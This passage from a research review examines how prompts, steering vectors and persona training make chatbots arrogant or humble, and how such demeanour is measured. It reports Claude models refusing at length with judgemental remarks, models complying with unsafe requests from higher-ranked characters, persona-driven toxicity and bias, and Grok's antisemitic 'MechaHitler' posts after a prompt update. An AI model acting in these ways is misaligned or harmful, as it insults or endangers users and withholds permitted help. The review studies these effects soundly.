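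Xu and Sheng write that editing makes a model follow a style substantially more closely than a system prompt does, but their figures support this only for combinations of styles. This could matter for arrogance, which might itself be a combination of styles.

Their edits also had side effects. In one model, the average insult score rose from 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they attribute mainly to blunt styles such as pessimism. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by more than three points in both models tested. They suggest that editing makes a model slightly more willing to state unverified claims confidently. They didn't run these tests on models with a style prompt, so the side effects could come from the styles themselves rather than the editing.

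Neither technique could easily replace the prompts in the political experiment. A vector changes a model's general manner but supplies no facts, and Xu and Sheng got inconsistent results when they tried to create a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids. To play an arrogant park ranger from Arizona, a model would still need a written biography, because the vector could supply only the arrogance.

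### Is arrogance one direction or several?

The codebook treats arrogance as a set of behaviours that can occur separately. A model might represent them separately too, with one direction for superiority, another for hostility and a third for certainty, or it might have a single direction that produces all of them.

Finding an arrogance vector would not show that arrogance is a single trait inside the model, because subtracting one average from another always gives exactly one direction, however many parts the trait has. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs an instruction to show self-importance, entitlement and confidence in one's own leadership with an instruction to show humility, altruism and no desire for recognition. A vector built from this pair would mix all of these qualities, and would concern modesty more than the limits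 of one's knowledge.

A single vector also makes humility the exact reverse of arrogance, whereas under the codebook a text can show both or neither.

A better test would be to build a separate vector for each of the three arrogant labels, add one at a time and score the text for all three. If adding the vector for absolutism also made a model condescending, the two would probably share a direction. None of the studies above ran this test, but Zeng and colleagues came fairly close by building separate vectors for impolite, angry, sarcastic and assertive behaviour. Their definition of assertiveness, confident language with little hedging, does not include hostility.

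They then added pairs of vectors to Qwen3-8B at full strength. In 40 of the 171 pairs, the vectors weakened each other, and both traits scored over 20 points lower than when added alone. Many of these pairs included the angry, impolite or sarcastic vector, so a developer can't assume that adding hostility to rudeness will make a model strongly express both. The vectors that weakened each other tended to point in more similar directions than those that combined well, so their combined effect may have been too strong for the model to write normally.

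Studies disagree about whether the directions for other traits are independent. Frising and Balcells found that their Big Five directions were nearly independent, but *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study by Bhandari and colleagues that found the opposite. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that the vectors for warmth and sycophancy overlap, and that steering a model away from sycophancy also makes it less warm. By analogy, a vector meant to make a humble chatbot less servile might also make it colder.

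Other work suggests that broad traits can be separated into components. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) treats sycophancy as a mixture of simpler personality traits, each with its own direction. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) changed the warmth and social distance of a small model's replies by adjusting one number in its activations, though the replies became somewhat less coherent.

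*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) comes closer to studying arrogance. It amplified internal features linked to narcissism and two other antisocial traits in Llama 3.3 70B. It reports that the model has separable circuits for antisocial behaviour, and that exploitation appeared without deception. The study uses "narcissism" to mean grandiosity and entitlement, which are closer to the boasting that the codebook excludes than to contempt for other people's views.

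## How arrogance and humility in text are scored

An instruction to be arrogant does not guarantee arrogant text, so researchers need a way to score what people and chatbots write. D'Alonzo and colleagues had people label a small set of Reddit posts, then used those posts to test a language model that could label comments automatically.

### Labelling posts by hand

The three annotators were two undergraduates in computer science and philosophy and a graduate student in design and media. They started with 350 posts from eight political forums on Reddit, including r/Liberal and r/Conservative. They labelled the first fifty together to settle what the labels meant, then worked in batches of up to 100, with two people labelling each post independently. After each batch they discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions where necessary. Finally, all three reviewed every post again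 and agreed on its labels. The whole process took at least forty hours.

Each post then received an overall category by majority, so a post with two humble labels and one arrogant label counted as humble. If humble and arrogant labels tied, the annotators split the post into parts, which is presumably how 350 posts became 359. The final set had 75 humble posts, 229 neutral ones and 55 arrogant ones.

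To calculate averages, D'Alonzo and colleagues coded humble text as 1, neutral text as 0 and arrogant text as -1. A person who writes one humble comment and one arrogant comment therefore gets the same average as someone who writes two neutral comments.

### How far the annotators agreed

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement about rare labels, because two annotators who almost never use a label will agree on nearly every post. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

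κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of posts on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance if each applied the label to the same number of posts but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose that two annotators each mark 5 of 100 posts as condescending, but only one post is on both lists. They disagree about eight posts and agree about 92, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. By chance, both would mark a post 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would leave it unmarked 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.905. Kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16, which is low despite the 92 percent agreement because the annotators hardly agree about which posts are condescending.

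The table shows the average kappa for each label in the three rounds of independent labelling, and the number of posts with that label in the final set.

| Label | Posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges personal beliefs | 54 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Engages respectfully | 11 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Recognises limitations | 8 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Seeks out new information | 18 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
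| Tribalistic language | 21 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Condescension | 23 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| Close-minded absolutism | 16 | 0.20 | -0.01 | 0.22 |

Average agreement between annotators in the last round is 0.63, which D'Alonzo and colleagues describe as moderate, but it is 0.79 for the four humble labels and only 0.42 for the three arrogant ones. Humble text often contains easily spotted features, such as "I think" or a question, whereas an annotator has to judge whether a remark is dismissive. Discussion raised agreement a great deal on tribalistic language and hardly at all on absolutism.

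Small differences between these figures mean little because the labels are rare. In the example above, a second shared post would raise kappa from 0.16 to 0.37, so one or two posts might account for the gap between absolutism and condescension. The perfect score for recognising limitations must also depend on very few posts.

D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that the low kappas had little effect on their later results because all three annotators reviewed the final labels. The review produced agreed labels for every post, but it can't show that three other people would have chosen the same ones. For condescension and absolutism, there is good reason to doubt that they would have.

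### The automatic classifier

D'Alonzo and colleagues tried seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. No combination of model and prompt achieved an average F1 above 0.52 on the individual labels, so they asked for the overall category instead and chose GPT-4.1. They included the codebook's definitions in its prompt but no example posts, because the models relied too heavily on details of the examples. They also instructed the model to choose "neutral" when in doubt.

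| Method | F1, humble | F1, neutral | F1, arrogant | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Perspective API | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Random guessing | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.47 |

GPT-4.1 is much better than Perspective API at finding arrogance, but its overall score of 0.74 overstates its accuracy on the non-neutral posts, which matter most here. The score is an average weighted by category size, and nearly two thirds of the posts are neutral.

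GPT-4.1 finds 58% of arrogant posts (a recall of 0.58), and 55% of its "arrogant" labels are correct (a precision of 0.55). In a set with 55 arrogant posts, it finds about 32 and misses 23, nearly all of which it labels neutral. It also wrongly labels about 26 other posts arrogant.

Some of these false alarms are arguably mistakes in the human labels. One post called another user a supporter of paedophiles and told him to get a life. The annotators had marked it as a personal attack, but D'Alonzo and colleagues dropped that label because it was too rare, and the post became "neutral". In other cases GPT-4.1 flagged a post for an insult that the writer was only quoting.

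D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that the errors are nearly symmetrical, so they should partly cancel out in averages, and that the classifier's tendency to choose "neutral" makes measured effects too small. A rough calculation from the reported precision and recall supports the second point: purely humble posts would average about 0.6 instead of 1, and purely arrogant posts about -0.6 instead of -1. The errors cancel less completely than the first point suggests, because GPT-4.1 labels about 11 percent of neutral posts arrogant and only about 6 percent humble. Purely neutral posts would therefore average about -0.05, which is slightly arrogant.

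The classifier also uses narrower definitions than the annotators did. Under its prompt, condescension must be directed at the reader of the comment, and tribalistic language must explicitly portray a group as evil, less human or an existential threat. The codebook's example of condescension, the insult to believers in the Covid vaccines, seems to meet neither condition, so the classifier's misses may include scorn for third parties.

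### Detectors of patronising language

Research on detecting condescension mostly concerns patronising language about vulnerable groups, such as refugees or homeless people. *Don't Patronize Me!* (2020) introduced a widely used collection of paragraphs from news stories. It reports that patronising language is hard for both people and software to identify, partly because it takes knowledge of the world. For example, a reader has to know something about poverty to see that a proposed solution is shallow.

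Progress since then has been modest. *UMass PCL at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (2022) reports an F1 of 0.55 for a combination of several models in a competition based on this collection. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) achieved 0.53 on part of the same collection by further training BERT, a fairly small language model, on labelled paragraphs. The model found about half of the 105 patronising paragraphs in their test. GPT-4.1's 0.56 for arrogant posts is close to both results, although the three tests used different texts and definitions.

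Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PclGPT*, report much higher scores. Their model, which they trained on patronising language, scored 0.81 on the news paragraphs and 0.89 on TalkDown, a collection of Reddit comments and replies. GPT-4, without special training, scored 0.54 and 0.61. These figures appear to be averages over patronising and ordinary text, because one model's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which cannot happen for a single category. Ordinary text is easier to recognise, so the scores for patronising text alone are probably lower.

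The gap between the trained model and GPT-4 is still large enough to suggest that training on labelled examples would improve an arrogance detector. D'Alonzo and colleagues had only 55 arrogant posts, far too few to train one. Wang and colleagues used more than 10,000 news paragraphs and tens of thousands of Reddit exchanges.

They also found that Perspective API gives patronising text much lower toxicity scores than hate speech, which fits its poor performance on arrogant posts.

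Quotations are also a problem for these detectors because, as Xiang and colleagues point out, a news story may quote a patronising remark without endorsing it. They also found that words such as "crippling" and "vulnerable" appear in both factual and pitying sentences, so vocabulary alone doesn't reliably distinguish them.

A detector of patronising language might not detect arrogance in a chatbot. Patronising writers often mean well and express pity or admiration, whereas the arrogant prompt in the political experiment is an instruction to belittle an opponent's views or intellect. TalkDown is the closer match because its comments are replies to other people.

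### Language models as judges

GPT-4.1 acts as a model judge when it scores a chatbot's replies instead of a person's. Evidence on how well such judges recognise an unpleasant manner is mixed. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), models compared pairs of replies to hate speech. On aggressiveness, the best kappa between a model and human raters was 0.16, the same as in the worked example above. The best judges were open models such as Qwen 2.5 and OLMo 2, and stronger models might do better. The kappa between GPT-4.1 and the final labels for the Reddit posts was much higher, at 0.49.

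*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared how three model judges and 151 human raters scored answers from 25 models on five traits, including boldness (original, confident and opinionated) and deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement). These two traits are the closest to arrogance and humility, though neither involves contempt. The judges agreed with each other least on these two traits, with average correlations of 0.48 for boldness and 0.32 for deference. Across the 25 models, the judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.55 for boldness but only 0.25 for deference.

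People also disagreed about these traits, which makes it hard to say how good a judge should be. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem with ratings of software documentation and code. Researchers usually compare a judge with a single label that combines several people's ratings. He and colleagues also measured how well each person's ratings matched the combined ratings of the others, which gives a fair human standard. In all three datasets, the best judge from the original study fell short of that standard overall. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better.

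Judges sometimes seemed to outperform people on the items that people disputed most, but this advantage came from how researchers had selected the items. An item counted as disputed because its raters disagreed, so those raters were bound to agree poorly on it, while the judge's ratings played no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person gained a similar advantage.

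No comparable human standard exists for arrogance. GPT-4.1's kappa of 0.49 and the annotators' 0.63 do not show that the model is nearly as reliable as a person, because they measure different things. The annotators' figure is the average agreement between two people across seven separate labels, while the model's figure is its agreement with a group decision on one choice among three categories. He et al. recommend at least four raters per item for their method, but only two people labelled each Reddit post independently.

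### Scoring the chatbots' own replies

In the political experiment, D'Alonzo and colleagues used their classifier to score participants' comments, but they report no scores for the chatbots' replies. They describe the conditions as "overwhelmingly" arrogant, neutral or humble without giving a figure. Many participants in the arrogant condition left because they found the conversation too toxic, so at least some of the replies must have been hostile. It is not known how often the chatbots condescended, demonised opponents or merely sounded dogmatic.

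Running the classifier on the replies would help, but it would not be an independent test, because the chatbots' prompts and the classifier's prompt contain nearly the same definitions. A humble chatbot that wrote "my information may be incomplete" would be repeating its instruction almost word for word, and the classifier is prompted to detect exactly that. A high score would show that the chatbot had followed the codebook, but not that readers found the reply humble.

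The chatbots also ran on ChatGPT, so one OpenAI model would be scoring another. Contreras avoided this by having judges rate only models from other developers, since a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

The classifier's error rates also might not apply to a chatbot's replies, because D'Alonzo and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts, which are often short and full of slang and sarcasm. A chatbot tends to write complete, orderly paragraphs, and may put an insult, an opinion and a question into the same reply. Even in participants' comments, GPT-4.1 may sometimes have scored its own wording, because some participants could post its rewrite of their draft.

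Mixed replies also expose a weakness in the majority rule. Suppose that the café owner from the experiment's list of characters wrote this invented reply:

"I only know my own café's bills, so I may be wrong about yours. Which state are you in? You might try reading the bill before complaining about it, if you can manage the long words."

The reply has two labels for humility (recognising a limitation and seeking information) and one for arrogance (condescension), so it counts as humble, though few people who received it would agree. The rule counts types of behaviour and ignores their severity, so two mild signs of humility outweigh one serious insult.

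GPT-4.1 might classify the reply differently, because its prompt doesn't include the majority rule. The prompt has an instruction to look for signs of any humble or arrogant behaviour, but no instruction for replies that contain both.

A better check would be to have people apply all seven labels to a sample of replies from each condition, without knowing which condition each reply came from. Other readers, who had never seen the codebook, could rate how arrogant each reply seemed. At the original annotators' speed, labelling about a hundred replies per condition would take roughly forty hours.

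### Why a questionnaire is a poor substitute

Models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they do, so a personality test would be a poor measure of a chatbot's humility, although it would be much quicker. In such a test, a researcher could instruct the chatbot to be humble and then ask whether it agrees with statements such as "I am open to revising my important beliefs".

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models questionnaires about personality and self-control, then tested them on tasks involving risk, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24 percent of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, so this mismatch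 between questionnaire answers and behaviour may not affect every model equally.

Han and colleagues also instructed models to be agreeable, which is closer to a demeanour instruction. To test for sycophancy, they asked a model about a moral dilemma, repeated the question with a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model changed its answer. The association between the agreeable persona and self-reported agreeableness had a coefficient of 3.95, but the coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The result varied with the persona's wording, but the strongest association with sycophancy was only 0.32.

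The experiment shows that a large change on a questionnaire can occur with almost no change in a related behaviour. It doesn't show that the persona left the models' manner unchanged, because Han and colleagues didn't score warmth, and a model could have sounded much warmer while sticking to its answer.

One possible explanation is that questions written for people do not suit language models. Contreras tested this with 300 new questions about chatbot behaviour, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models' answers were very consistent, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. For instance, Llama 4 Maverick's own answers put it slightly below average for guardedness, while human ratings put it well above.

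Contreras also found that models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same kind of behaviour. A researcher who checked a questionnaire only against a model judge might therefore think it had worked. The difference is only suggestive because the study covered 25 models.

The most direct evidence about humility comes from *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026). They gave a questionnaire on intellectual humility to seven models and to 35 physicians and psychologists. Both groups also judged whether fictional patients qualified for disability support. The models rated themselves humbler, averaging 41.4 to the experts' 29.0. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned had no significant relation to decisions about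 support, and humility scores did not predict how consistent those decisions were. Consistency is not the same as humility, so the study did not test whether the models' written answers were humble. All seven models scored close to 41, so it would be hard to tell a humble model from an arrogant one by questionnaire alone.

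## Condescension and hostility towards groups

Because D'Alonzo and colleagues published no scores for their chatbots' replies, the best evidence on condescension and hostility comes from experiments with related characters, such as a bad-tempered person, a self-important flatterer or a boss. In these experiments, a model's text becomes much more hostile when it plays a bad-tempered character. Self-importance and high rank have weaker effects, and the self-important character mostly gives compliments.

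In 2023, Deshpande and colleagues showed in *Toxicity in ChatGPT* that a persona can make a chatbot abusive. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that a persona in the system prompt can shift a model's toxicity or political bias. More recent studies describe personality traits one at a time, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change.

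### Self-importance and bad temper

HEXACO is a model of human personality with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*, wrote a high and a low description of each trait and gave them to GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. (This is not the team that built PclGPT.)

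Humility in HEXACO mostly concerns status and greed. A person high in it is described as someone who avoids manipulating others, rarely feels tempted to break rules, doesn't care about luxury and doesn't feel entitled to special status. A person low in it is described as someone who flatters people to get what they want, breaks rules for profit, wants material gain and has "a strong sense of self-importance". Only the self-importance has much to do with arrogance, and neither description mentions knowledge or opinions.

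The description of low agreeableness is closer to the codebook's idea of arrogance. It describes someone who holds grudges, criticises others' shortcomings, stubbornly defends their own views and gets angry easily. An agreeable person forgives, judges leniently, compromises and keeps their temper.

Wang and colleagues first gave the models a personality questionnaire, and the answers changed as intended. They then ran three tests of what the models write and choose:

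- The models continued 1,199 sentence openings that tend to provoke toxic text. Perspective API scored the toxicity of each continuation, and a program called VADER, which relies on a list of emotional words, classed it as positive, negative or neither.
- The models continued 3,014 openings about professions, genders, races, religions and political ideologies, with the same scoring.
- The models answered 29,246 multiple-choice questions about two people from different social groups. The text never contains enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is always "unknown".

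For the multiple-choice questions, they calculated a bias score:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × biased answers / all answers other than "unknown" − 1)

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 90 of 100 questions and picks a person in the other 10, and 8 of those 10 choices match a stereotype. Its accuracy is 0.9, so its bias score is 0.1 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.06, or 6 percent. A negative score means the model's choices tend to go against the stereotype.

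The table shows averages over the three models, calculated from the published results. The figures for toxicity and sentiment are for the provocative openings.

| Description in the prompt | Toxicity, out of 100 | Positive text | Negative text | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 25% | 21% | 1.0% |
| High honesty-humility | 12.0 | 42% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Low honesty-humility | 13.8 | 67% | 4% | 1.6% |
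| High agreeableness | 8.7 | 54% | 11% | 0.6% |
| Low agreeableness | 33.8 | 13% | 44% | 3.9% |

All three models became more toxic when given a description of low agreeableness. A description of low honesty-humility made them flatterers, and so less toxic than they were with no description. Given an opening about what the speaker thinks of anyone who criticises them, GPT-4o-mini called such a person an "absolute fool" under the disagreeable description (toxicity score 61.2) and an "absolute genius" under the self-important one (2.4). The self-important description begins with flattery, so this doesn't show that self-importance alone makes a model pleasant.

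Average toxicity fell from 20.2 to 12.0 with the humble description, but most of this drop may have little to do with humility. Ten of the twelve descriptions lowered the average. The low-extraversion description, of an awkward person who feels unpopular, lowered it to 14.2. The high and low honesty-humility descriptions differed by less than two points, and Llama was slightly more toxic with the humble description than with the self-important one.

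The openings about social groups are more relevant to us-against-them language. Low agreeableness raised their average toxicity from 3.1 to 10.0, with increases for every group, including right-wing politics (5.9 to 17.9), left-wing politics (4.7 to 10.6), Islam (5.1 to 12.4) and nursing (0.8 to 6.2). A character who is hostile towards all of these groups is not tribalistic, because tribalistic language needs a side to defend. The scores also measure the toxicity of the whole passage, so they don't show whether the abuse is aimed at the group in the opening.

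The bad-tempered character was more prejudiced too, although its description doesn't mention groups. Bias rose in all three models, most in Llama, where it went from 1.5 to 6.4 percent. These scores are low on a scale that runs to 100 because the models usually gave the correct answer or made errors that partly cancelled out. Low honesty-humility increased bias in GPT-4o-mini and Llama but not in Qwen.

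### Superiors and subordinates

A model can also be given a superior position without any instruction about its manner. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, University of North Carolina, 2026) describes simulated conversations between characters of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher or a head chef and a sous chef. The study used 14 pairs of jobs and six models, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Human raters agreed that the two characters differed in status in 96.5 percent of the pairs they checked.

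Vijjini and colleagues counted "I", "we" and related words such as "my" and "our", because leaders tend to favour "we". They also measured how far each speaker adopted the other's style, how often one character persuaded the other, and how often a character complied with an unsafe request. GPT-5 judged persuasion and compliance, and human raters agreed with it at least 80 percent of the time.

Each cell in the table gives the subordinate's number first and the superior's second. Pronoun figures are percentages of all the words the character wrote. The last two columns show how often the character's attempts at persuasion and its unsafe requests succeeded.

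| Model | "I" words | "We" words | Persuasion | Unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32 / 1.66 | 2.94 / 3.66 | 19.5% / 23.2% | 6.1% / 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.15 / 0.77 | 3.15 / 3.71 | 15.7% / 18.2% | 5.2% / 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.48 / 2.39 | 4.13 / 4.30 | 16.9% / 18.5% | 5.8% / 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.08 / 2.02 | 3.91 / 4.07 | 20.5% / 26.6% | 7.0% / 9.0% |
| Phi | 0.35 / 0.36 | 1.30 / 1.34 | 18.3% / 24.7% | 6.4% / 8.7% |
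| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.23 / 0.23 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 25.0% / 30.9% | 8.1% / 11.5% |

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, quotes Vijjini as saying that a chatbot in the role of boss "starts talking like a boss". For pronouns, this is clearly true only of the two GPT models, where the standard deviations in the paper imply a gap of 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations between superior and subordinate. Vijjini and colleagues also count the two Llama models as showing the effect, but the gap there is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for a reader to notice.

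Genç and colleagues had to instruct their authoritative chatbots to say "we" and avoid "I", whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 shifted towards "we" and away from "I" when they were only given a senior job. A developer who makes a chatbot a "senior consultant" may therefore get some of the language of authority without asking for it. But this language need not be condescending, since a principal who says "we could try smaller groups" may be including the teacher in the decision. The study of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did not measure condescension or hostility.

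The results for style are, if anything, evidence against dismissiveness. Vijjini and colleagues compared how the two characters in a conversation used eight kinds of common words, such as articles and prepositions. Both characters moved towards the other's usage on six or seven of the eight in the Llama, Qwen and Phi models, and on about four in the GPT models. Superiors adapted about as much as subordinates, whereas among people the subordinate tends to adapt more.

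Superiors were more persuasive in every model, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and their unsafe requests succeeded 2.0 to 3.7 points more often. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain because the paper gives different figures for some models in different places. The requests also vary in seriousness, and one is for a dirty joke.

These last two results are as much about deference as about authority, because the subordinate gives in. They suggest that if an instruction to be humble makes a chatbot servile, users might more easily talk it into something unsafe. This is only a possibility, because Vijjini and colleagues varied rank and not humility.

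### What developers ask for by default

OpenAI and Anthropic instruct their models not to talk down to people. OpenAI's Model Spec of 2025 includes a rule against condescending language, which is reproduced in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It also includes a rule that refusals should be short and never "preachy". Anthropic's constitution of 2023, a list of principles for training Claude, favours answers that show moral awareness without sounding condescending.

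The longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 treats condescension as a fault of overcautious assistants. Claude should not doubt people's ability to handle information and make their own decisions, or lecture them when they haven't asked for moral guidance. The constitution also lets developers give Claude a persona through a system prompt, but Claude should ignore an instruction to demean users in ways they would not want.

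Under that rule, Claude could insult someone who had chosen to talk to a rude comedian, but not someone who wanted help with a bill. The political experiment is a harder case because participants had agreed to discuss politics and knew they could leave, but had not asked for contempt. A model that followed Anthropic's constitution might have softened the arrogant prompt or ignored it. The experiment used ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done.

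Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. Ahmed and colleagues wrote twenty test prompts for each of more than a hundred rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had language models judge the answers of 16 models. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79 percent of the time on average, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 84 percent. The judges were sometimes too literal, marking down answers that explained how to perform CPR because OpenAI's rule for emergencies called for a disclaimer and generic advice.

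The Claude models did badly on OpenAI's rule about refusals because they often refused at length and added comments that could seem judgemental. Newer models may be better, but the finding shows that a chatbot can be condescending when it refuses a request, even if it hasn't been told to be arrogant.

### Is arrogance harder to elicit than humility?

Models don't seem to resist an instruction to be rude, even though developers train them to be courteous. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) instructed three fairly small open models to be impolite, which they defined to include condescension, and, separately, to be respectful. Each model answered 50 questions under five wordings of each instruction. A model judge scored how strongly the answers showed the requested manner, from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (dominant). The scores below are converted from the paper's scale of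 0 to 100.

| Model | Impolite, when instructed to be | Respectful, when instructed to be |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 4.0 | 2.9 |

The models were about as rude as the scale allows, which counts against the idea that training makes models unable or unwilling to be rude. It does not prove that rudeness is easier to elicit than respect, because insults are easy to notice, while a respectful answer to a question about a leaky tap may look like any other answer.

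How easily a prompt can elicit a demeanour is also different from how much it changes the model. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that models are already fairly humble by default, so an arrogant instruction may still change a model more than a humble one.

Li and colleagues argue that training makes the helpful assistant the default without removing the other personas from the model's weights. To remove one, they had to retrain the weights against it. After they did this for impoliteness, the score for rudeness fell to zero in all three models, even when the models were told to be rude. Average scores on four tests of general ability fell by about two to five points. A company that never wanted its chatbot to be condescending could try this, but the chatbot would also lose the ability to play a rude comedian.

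Models have more trouble playing immoral characters. Li and colleagues also tested an "evil" persona, but had to adapt the prompts because the models sometimes produced too few usable answers. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how faithfully models play characters at several moral levels, from good to villainous. Performance fell as the characters became less moral, with the largest drop at the step to selfish, egoistic characters. Models had most trouble with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative", and models with strong safety training were disproportionately affected.

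These findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A model can be rude about a leaky tap with a few scornful phrases, but it has to hide the character's motives to play a manipulative courtier well, and open insults would spoil the portrayal. Arrogance, as the codebook defines it, is mostly open, so it probably resembles the rudeness that Li and colleagues tested more than the scheming that models have difficulty portraying.

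### Refusal and softening

The arrogant prompt's instruction to portray opponents as less than human seems to be the one a model is most likely to refuse. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits hateful content about protected groups, including insults that dehumanise people because of traits such as race or religion. Political parties are not usually protected groups, but people of a particular nationality are. A chatbot might therefore demonise Republicans or Democrats when discussing climate change but hold back when discussing immigration if the "opponents" were migrants.

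D'Alonzo and colleagues do not report any refusals, and the wording of their prompt would make it hard to notice if the model softened its output. The prompt requires only one of the listed behaviours, so the model could write something condescending and leave out dehumanising language. It could also use the mildest version of tribalistic language, calling a party a threat to democracy without suggesting that its voters are less than human.

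A test of softening would require a prompt whose only instruction is to use dehumanising language, with separate counts of refusals, milder substitutes and full compliance. The toxicity scores in Wang and colleagues' study show that models will insult people when playing a bad-tempered character, but they don't test softening because none of the character descriptions included an instruction to dehumanise anyone.

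### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of a deployed chatbot producing hostile text about a group involved a milder instruction. On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Many people saw the posts before xAI deleted them.

xAI apologised in a statement on 12 July. It blamed an update to the software around the language model, not the model itself, and said that the update had been live for 16 hours. It singled out three instructions. One described Grok as blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third was to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances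 and to echo the extremist views in users' posts.

The posts are documented, but the explanation for them comes from xAI. The company said it had identified the lines through experiments, but it did not publish the results. To check the claim, outsiders would need the same version of Grok, its full prompt and the threads it was answering.

If xAI is right, a demeanour instruction can lead to hostility towards a group without mentioning that group. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and only the first resembles an instruction to be arrogant. The instruction to match the tone of other posts may have done more harm, because it let hostile users set the tone. An arrogant chatbot in a private conversation with a polite person would have no hostile tone to match.

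### When one trait brings others

Fitz and colleagues provide further evidence that a personality prompt can change more than a model's manner. They described each personality with adjectives strengthened by "extremely" and gave the model standard tests. Prompting for low conscientiousness, a careless and disorganised personality, lowered scores on tests of truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy. In GPT-4.1, personality prompts also changed scores for general knowledge. However, the adjectives for low conscientiousness include "irresponsible" and "negligent", so the prompt itself was not morally neutral.

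They also combined low agreeableness and low conscientiousness with high extraversion, a profile that psychologists link to narcissism and two other antisocial traits. If a model associates "arrogant" with a similar profile, a one-word instruction could make it careless as well as rude. Listing specific behaviours instead should reduce this risk.

Adding an instruction to remove an unwanted side effect doesn't always work. Vijjini and colleagues described each effect of rank to the models and told them not to show it. For GPT-5, the gap in persuasion between superior and subordinate fell from 2.5 points to 0.2, but the instruction also made the model resist almost all persuasion, with success rates below 2 percent for both ranks. The gap in the use of "we" grew from 0.56 to 0.69 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction nearly eliminated the pronoun gap but left most of the gap in persuasion.

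None of these studies tested whether prompting a model to show one of the codebook's three arrogant behaviours also produces the others. An instruction to be condescending might also make a model dogmatic, since both involve dismissing what the other person thinks. It seems less likely to make the model tribalistic unless the conversation involves an opposing group, as a political argument does.

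## Certainty, hedging and accuracy

A demeanour instruction can change how certain a model sounds, the confidence it states as a number, and whether its answer is right, and a change in one need not change the others. Suppose a passenger asks a ticket clerk where the Leeds train leaves from. An arrogant clerk might say "Platform 4, obviously", and a humble one "I think it's platform 4, but do check the board". If asked how likely the answer is to be correct, the arrogant clerk might say 99 percent and the humble one 70. Both clerks name the same platform, so their answers are equally accurate.

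The codebook covers only wording, so an absolutist statement counts as arrogant whether or not it is true. Evidence about stated confidence and accuracy comes from other experiments, mostly with factual questions.

### Calibration

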